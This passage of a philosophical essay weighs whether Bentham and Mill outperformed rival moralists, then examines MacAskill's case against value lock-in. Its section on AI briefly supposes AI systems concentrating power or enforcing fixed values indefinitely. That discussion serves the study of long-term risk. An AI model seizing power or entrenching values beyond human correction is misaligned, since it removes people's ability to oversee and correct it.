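Scholars disagree even about whether Bentham was a feminist. *Social order, cooperation, and the way out* (Rudan, 2024) describes how Lea Campos Boralevi called him the "father of feminism" in 1978, and Terence Ball replied in 1980 that his reputation as a feminist was "almost entirely without foundation". Campos Boralevi used Bentham's unpublished manuscripts to argue that the principle of utility consistently led him to support women's rights. Ball thought Bentham hesitated about votes for women because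 he believed women were biologically inferior, and not only out of political caution.

Both could find support in Bentham's writing. He says in the *Introduction* that women are commonly inferior to men in "strength of intellectual powers", although Rudan thinks he blamed much of the difference on their education and social position. He wanted to allow divorce because, he thought, a woman who could not leave a man she detested lived in a kind of slavery. But he gave the husband authority over the household, arguing that someone had to settle disputes and that the stronger party could more easily enforce his decisions. Stephen used much the same reasoning against Mill eighty years later.

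So three men who judged laws by their effects disagreed about who should rule a marriage. The principle of utility did not settle the question, because the answer also depended on their beliefs about women and about the effects of changing the law.

Even so, these failures weaken the case for systematic ethics less than they might seem to, because MacAskill's test is about bold departures from common sense, and Mill's belief in British rule over India was not bold. A theory whose followers sometimes share their neighbours' mistakes can still improve on common sense overall. A bold claim that turned out wrong would count for more. Bentham's defence of infanticide by desperate unmarried mothers may be one, since most people still reject it. The usual list also leaves out successes, such as Mill's public attack in 1850 on the essayist Thomas Carlyle for claiming that some races are born to serve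 others.

The kinds of question on which Bentham and Mill failed matter more than the number of failures. On slavery, Bentham weighed the owners' security against the slaves' freedom, and on India, Mill weighed self-rule against what he took to be better administration. Such trade-offs hardly arise in the three celebrated texts. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they give no reason to trust the theory more on such questions.

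### Kant and the forerunners

The examples used against Kant are also selective. In the podcast passage that Vacchablogga quotes, MacAskill says that Kant thought suicide was wrong and masturbation was worse, ruled out organ donation, and had moral doubts even about cutting off one's hair to give it away. Kant and Bentham differ less on masturbation than this suggests, because Bentham also thought it pernicious.

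Kant did hold worse views than these. He wrote racist things about other peoples, and he thought that we owe animals nothing directly, so cruelty to them is wrong only because it violates a duty to our own humanity. But late in life he changed his mind about other peoples, and the views on colonialism in his *Perpetual Peace* (1795) were well ahead of Mill's in 1861. Kant wrote that Europeans treated the inhabitants of the lands they discovered as nothing. In India, he said, they brought in troops under the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, war and famine followed.

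A fair comparison would need a representative sample of each man's bold claims, which Vacchablogga admits is hard to define. Kantians would want to include Kant's general claims about human dignity and autonomy, while his opponents would rather include his views on organ donation.

There were other rivals besides Kant. Humphrey Primatt, an English clergyman, wrote a book against the "Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals" in 1776, thirteen years before Bentham's footnote. The word "sin" in his title shows that he saw this as a matter of religious duty. Ireland passed a law against some kinds of cruelty to animals in 1635, and Massachusetts had one by 1641.

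Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, seventy-seven years before Mill's book. She was not a complete outsider to the utilitarian movement, since she married William Godwin, whom Schultz (2017), in *The Happiness Philosophers*, counts among the great utilitarians, but the marriage came five years after her book. By Mill's time there was also an organised campaign. In *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), Harriet Taylor Mill told British readers about public meetings in the United States where people demanded full political and civil equality for women. Mill was ahead of most of his contemporaries in 1869, but many people had already argued for women's equality.

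Homosexuality looks like the utilitarians' best case, but Singer overstated it on the Good Fight podcast when he said that they had defended gay people long before anybody else dared even to talk about the subject. Bentham himself didn't dare to talk about it in public, and his essay answers Montesquieu and Voltaire, who had both discussed it in print. Only about six years after he wrote, the French penal code of 1791 left sodomy out of its list of crimes, and the legislators can't have got the idea from an unpublished English manuscript. Bentham was still unusual, because he had much less company in England and the French code contains nothing like his detailed argument, but people could reach the same legal conclusion without him.

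These forerunners show that other starting points could lead to the same views, not that utilitarianism was useless. The useful comparison is therefore between the share of utilitarians who held those views and the share of everyone else who did, and neither can be calculated from a list of famous successes.

### What else could have caused their views

A confounder is a third factor that could explain both a person's theory and their particular views. National culture may be one. Bentham and Mill were English, while Kant and most of his early followers were German. England had a long tradition of writing about animals and women, from the seventeenth-century philosopher Margaret Cavendish, who condemned hunting, to Primatt and Wollstonecraft. Perhaps a tolerant culture produced both utilitarianism and the views that people now admire in utilitarians.

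This explanation fits animals fairly well but homosexuality badly, because English law on that subject lagged behind that of other European states. It also can't explain why James Mill and Stephen, who lived in the same country, disagreed with John Stuart Mill about women.

Temperament is harder to rule out, because a compassionate or contrary person might be drawn to utilitarianism and to unpopular causes separately. Bentham said he first became concerned about the position of women when he was eleven, long before he had a theory to derive that concern from. Mill opens *The Subjection of Women* by saying he had held its main opinion from "the very earliest period" at which he had any opinions on social or political matters. Their later arguments could partly be rationalisations of what they already felt.

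Mill's statement also counts against the idea that he got his view from Harriet Taylor, whom he fell in love with in 1830, when he was twenty-four. She could still have changed what he did with the view. Turner describes her as his closest collaborator on social questions, and Mill thought her a more creative thinker than himself.

Another possible cause is Mill's liberalism. Reeves (2014), in *Mill and feminism*, argues that Mill's belief in equal individual freedom "led inevitably" from *On Liberty* to *The Subjection of Women*. Mill's disagreement with Stephen supports this. Stephen accepted the public interest as the test of a law but rejected Mill's principle that people should generally run their own lives, and he reached the opposite conclusion about women's equality. The principle of liberty therefore seems to explain much of Mill's position. But the two explanations overlap, because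 Mill defended liberty on the ground that it makes people better off in the long run.

The reasoning in the texts is evidence against all this. It is weakest for women, where both men's sympathies seem to have come before their arguments. It is strongest for homosexuality, because if Bentham meant even half of the disgust he expressed in his essay, he followed his principle to a conclusion he did not want.

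Mill's views on animals offer similar evidence. The philosopher William Whewell objected that most people would not tolerate a morality that gave weight to animals' pleasures. According to Turner, Mill replied in 1852 that white Americans in the South would not tolerate giving up any of their happiness for the greater happiness of Black people, and said that he was willing to "stake the whole question" on animals. Mill could have softened his theory, but he publicly accepted an unpopular view because his utilitarianism required it.

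The sample is still tiny, and the two men in it did not form their views independently. Bentham helped to educate Mill, who edited one of Bentham's books in his early twenties. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would fix the lists of authors and questions before anyone looked up the answers. Researchers could include everyone who published a work of moral philosophy in Britain, France or the German states between 1750 and 1870. They could find these writers in old library catalogues, because modern textbooks cover only a selection of them. The questions should include colonial rule, slavery, prisons and infanticide as well as women, animals and homosexuality. Researchers would have to drop any question on which people today are still divided.

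One group of coders would then read each author's conclusions and mark them as ahead of, level with or behind common opinion in that country and decade. They should not see the author's name or arguments, since a page of Bentham's reasoning would reveal his theory. A separate group would classify each author's theory without seeing the scores, using rules the researchers had written beforehand. Otherwise they might be tempted to classify Stephen as a non-utilitarian because of his views on women.

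Few authors of the period wrote about homosexuality at all, so silence would need its own category. Manuscripts are a more awkward problem. Counting only published work would exclude Bentham's defence of homosexuality, his boldest success, but counting manuscripts would require researchers to search everyone else's papers as thoroughly as scholars have searched his.

Comparing authors within the same country would remove most of the effect of national culture, but not the effect of temperament. Even if the utilitarians did clearly better, their theory might not have produced their views. To test whether it did, researchers could look for people who adopted or abandoned utilitarianism as adults and check whether their opinions on the listed questions changed afterwards. This test would exclude Mill, who took up the theory at about fifteen.

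## What past moral errors imply about fixing values

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that nobody should make today's values permanent, because earlier generations were very confident in terrible views and ours probably is too. This lesson from moral history does not depend on whether utilitarians did better than their rivals.

He calls the danger value lock-in. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of the book, quotes his definition of lock-in as an event that makes a single value system, or set of value systems, last for an extremely long time. People living after such an event can no longer correct the mistakes in those values.

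China once went some way towards fixing its values in place. Many schools of thought competed there until the Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BC, burned books and executed scholars. Under the Han dynasty that followed, Confucians rose to high office and Confucianism became the philosophy of government. Even so, later thinkers could reinterpret Confucianism and later governments could abandon it.

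### Why AI could make values permanent

Ideologies usually lose power because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, or rivals defeat them. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these causes of change. Software can be copied indefinitely, and MacAskill's online *End Notes* quote Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "there would be no question of the machines dying". A government that built its own goals into AI systems, and used them to run the state, would not need to worry about the next generation's loyalty. In the interview *Will MacAskill* (2022), MacAskill told Dwarkesh Patel that if communism had won the twentieth century's war of ideas and produced a world government, that government might have used AI, cloning or anti-ageing technology to keep society communist for ever.

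AI could also help someone get that much power in the first place. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2022, MacAskill said that AI systems able to do research could speed up technological progress enormously. This might concentrate power in a single company, a single country or the AI systems themselves.

In the *End Notes* he puts the chance of lock-in at some point above 80%, if civilisation survives until then, and the chance of it this century above 10%. He stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. He worries more about bad human values being locked in than about AI systems with alien goals taking control.

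In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that technology works like this. He points out that writing caused an explosion of new ideas rather than narrowing their range. He also considers it utopian to assume, as a paper MacAskill cites does, that most of the world's great powers would agree to set up a permanent institution. But the comparison with writing is weak, because an AI police force might stop people from writing new books, which existing books cannot do. Lock-in could also happen without agreement among the great powers if one of them defeated the rest, and Schliesser himself notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

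### The argument from past errors

The book's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. The historian Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three-quarters of people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of bondage, including serfdom. Intelligence and learning did little to keep people from accepting slavery. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and Kant wrote that Black people and Native Americans could not govern themselves and served only as slaves.

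MacAskill does not think abolition was bound to happen. He guesses that if history were rerun a hundred times up to today's level of technology, at least 1% of people would still be slaves in ten to ninety of the reruns. Economic interest does not explain Britain's decision to abolish slavery well. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, and British consumers paid 48% more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery.

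His argument against fixing values has three premises:

1. Earlier generations were confident of moral views that were badly wrong.
2. We have no good reason to think that we are the first generation without such errors.
3. If we fixed our values now, we would preserve errors that we cannot see.

In a passage that the American Institute for Economic Research quotes in its review, MacAskill calls it "extraordinarily unlikely" that our generation is the first to get everything right. The philosopher Evan Williams had made a similar argument in 2015.

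Someone can accept the second premise without doubting any particular belief. Suppose a society holds twenty moral beliefs, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The society is therefore probably wrong about at least one of them, even though it has good grounds for confidence in each.

We may have already corrected the worst errors, but an Englishman in 1785 could have said the same, since Parliament had abolished the death penalty for witchcraft about fifty years earlier.

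### What Bentham and Mill add

Bentham and Mill play a small part in the book. The *End Notes* to its first eight chapters name them only once, as having touched on population ethics (how to value the creation of new people), and never mention Mill's *On Liberty*. Reason reports that the book compares its case for political experiments to Mill's argument that free expression lets the best ideas win. AIER also links the book's "marketplace of ideas" to Mill.

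Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker, is the hero of MacAskill's chapter on slavery. He kept a shop in Barbados and at first whipped some of the starving slaves who stole food from it. He changed his mind after talking to them about their lives. Later, slave rebellions in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica helped turn British opinion against slavery. So people discovered this error largely through the testimony and resistance of its victims.

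Bentham's essay on sex between men shows that someone could discover a moral error by argument, using facts that any educated person of the time could have known. So a society can look for its errors even when it can't tell which of its beliefs are wrong. Mill explains that general agreement on male rule was a poor substitute for this search, because nobody had ever tested male rule against an alternative. Value lock-in would make such tests permanently impossible.

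Suppose that in 1785 Parliament had permanently fixed English law on sodomy and marriage. Men would still face hanging for sex with each other. A wife's earnings would still belong to her husband, and he could still legally force sex on her. Bentham could have written the same essay and Mill the same book, and their arguments would have been just as good, but no later Parliament or court could have acted on them. The members who voted for this could have cited Blackstone in support, and would not have thought they were preserving an injustice.

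Making the nation's values permanent as well as its law would have been worse, because hardly anyone would then have seen a problem. If only the law were permanent, juries could still refuse to convict, and people could at least regret what they were unable to change.

### Why not fix the results of good reasoning?

Even if systematic ethics found errors that almost everyone else missed, the reformers' own errors are a reason not to make its conclusions permanent. The method is most useful when later generations can still apply it to their predecessors' conclusions. If Parliament had made Bentham's views permanent instead of Blackstone's, sex between men would have been legal from the start, but husbands would have kept their authority over the household, which Bentham defended. Mill rejected that authority on utilitarian grounds, but by then it would have been too late to change the law.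 Making Mill's views permanent instead would have preserved his defence of despotism in India.

If values stay open to change, people can also lose good ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the *End Notes*, observes that even reasonable moral views often imply that they should be locked in, since a rival view might otherwise take over with disastrous results. This objection is especially serious for MacAskill, because he thinks abolition could easily have failed. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers more than a century after Britain had abolished slavery. It is hard to see why someone shouldn't make the ban on slavery permanent if they could do so and leave everything else open.

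MacAskill accepts part of this. He describes a paradox in which a society may have to lock in a few things to keep the rest open. Ord suggests that humanity should perhaps commit permanently to avoiding extinction and other terrible outcomes, but should try to lock in nothing more for now.

The best rules to make permanent are those that protect people's ability to correct mistakes, such as protections for free speech. A ban on slavery also belongs in this group. Slaves could seldom publish, vote or testify against their owners, so slavery silenced the people who knew most about what was wrong with it. There is no such reason to make a detailed code of sexual or family morality permanent, however good the reasoning behind it.

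### Progress or only change

All of this assumes that moral views can improve. A sceptic will say that we praise Bentham only because we happen to agree with him, and that every generation finds its own values better than its ancestors'. For example, MacAskill told Patel that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be glad of it and would describe the murder of the Jews as moral progress.

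The example shows that later generations' approval proves very little. It also creates a difficulty for opponents of lock-in. If moral change were only drift, fixing our values would do no particular harm, because any values that replaced them would be no better.

Critics raised a similar objection to Karnofsky's essay on future-proof ethics, asking why anyone should care what future people think, since their views will just be different from ours. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that the reader has good reason to consider improvements, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, rather than whatever changes happen to come. He does not believe that morality is objective, but he still cares what he would think of his present choices if he had learned and reflected more.

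This distinguishes progress from the passage of time, but it does not prove that any particular change was progress. Karnofsky admits he has nothing to offer readers who see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change.

The reasons behind a change of moral view can sometimes help to show whether it is more than drift. Some of the arguments for punishing sodomy rested on factual claims, such as that it would depopulate the country, which people can check without agreeing about morality. A change of view that follows the correction of a false belief is more than drift. MacAskill suggests a broader standard in the *End Notes*. The correct moral view, on one way of understanding it, is the one a person would come to endorse with perfect information, unlimited time to reflect, experience of many kinds of life and exposure to every relevant argument. Contented descendants of victorious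 Nazis would fail this test badly, because the Nazis' victory would have depended on false beliefs about Jews and on killing the people best able to refute them. But nobody can carry out the test, and some moral disagreements might survive it.

Patel suggested to MacAskill that if moral change is a random walk and our present values are a lucky result, another thousand years of reflection might move them back towards the average. MacAskill agreed that we have probably done better than average, and cited abolition, feminism and democracy as gains we could have missed. But he denied that the walk is random, because good arguments influence what people believe, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". He would therefore like society to put off any step that might fix its values until reason, empathy and debate have had a long time to work, a period known as the long reflection. How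 much this would achieve depends on whether the influence of good arguments can outlast that of propaganda, self-interest and war. MacAskill hopes it can but gives little evidence.

### Promoting values while keeping them open

Schliesser accuses MacAskill and his movement of acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. He finds it odd that a writer who associates lock-in with conquerors wants to shape the values of the far future himself. In a later post, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he predicts that a programme to promote "desirable moral progress" will lead to ends and means that many people will find repugnant and resist.

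Part of this charge is unfair, because persuading people differs from locking in their values. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill's call for more "morally motivated heretics" like Lay. Lay had no power over the Quakers he harangued, and for years they mostly ignored him.

The charge is stronger against MacAskill's fallback position. He thinks that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should push for the locked-in values to be open-minded. Somebody would then have to decide which values count as open-minded and build them into institutions or machines that other people could not change. A devout believer who considers free debate about God harmful would not regard that decision as neutral.

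Schliesser would rather focus on institutions that keep any one group from deciding. He points out that China's many schools of thought flourished during the Warring States period, when no single government ruled the country. He thinks diversity of values can have peaceful sources too. He complains that institutions play almost no role in MacAskill's argument. The book does support free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities (new cities with their own laws). These would do little against a government powerful enough to abolish them, so Schliesser is right that keeping values open also depends on dividing power.

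### Why selection bias matters less here

Selective memory can bias the track-record argument because that argument depends on how often utilitarians were right compared with everyone else. The first premise of the argument against lock-in depends only on whether grave and confident errors happened. Slavery and the hanging of gay men did happen, even if someone picks them because they are striking examples. Likewise, a single case is enough to show that reasoning could sometimes expose an error at the time. Bentham's and Mill's failures weaken the track-record argument but support the argument against lock-in, because they are further examples of intelligent people being confidently wrong.

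The second premise depends on how common such errors were, since errors in one generation would be little evidence about ours. Slavery was common, and the early agricultural civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China all practised it.

Selection bias could still distort the claim that open societies correct more errors than they introduce. People remember that abolitionists won a public debate, and think less often about bad causes that gained support the same way. Eugenics attracted many reformers and scientists in free countries in the early twentieth century, including the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Those countries were later able to reject it only because its supporters had not been able to make their victory permanent.
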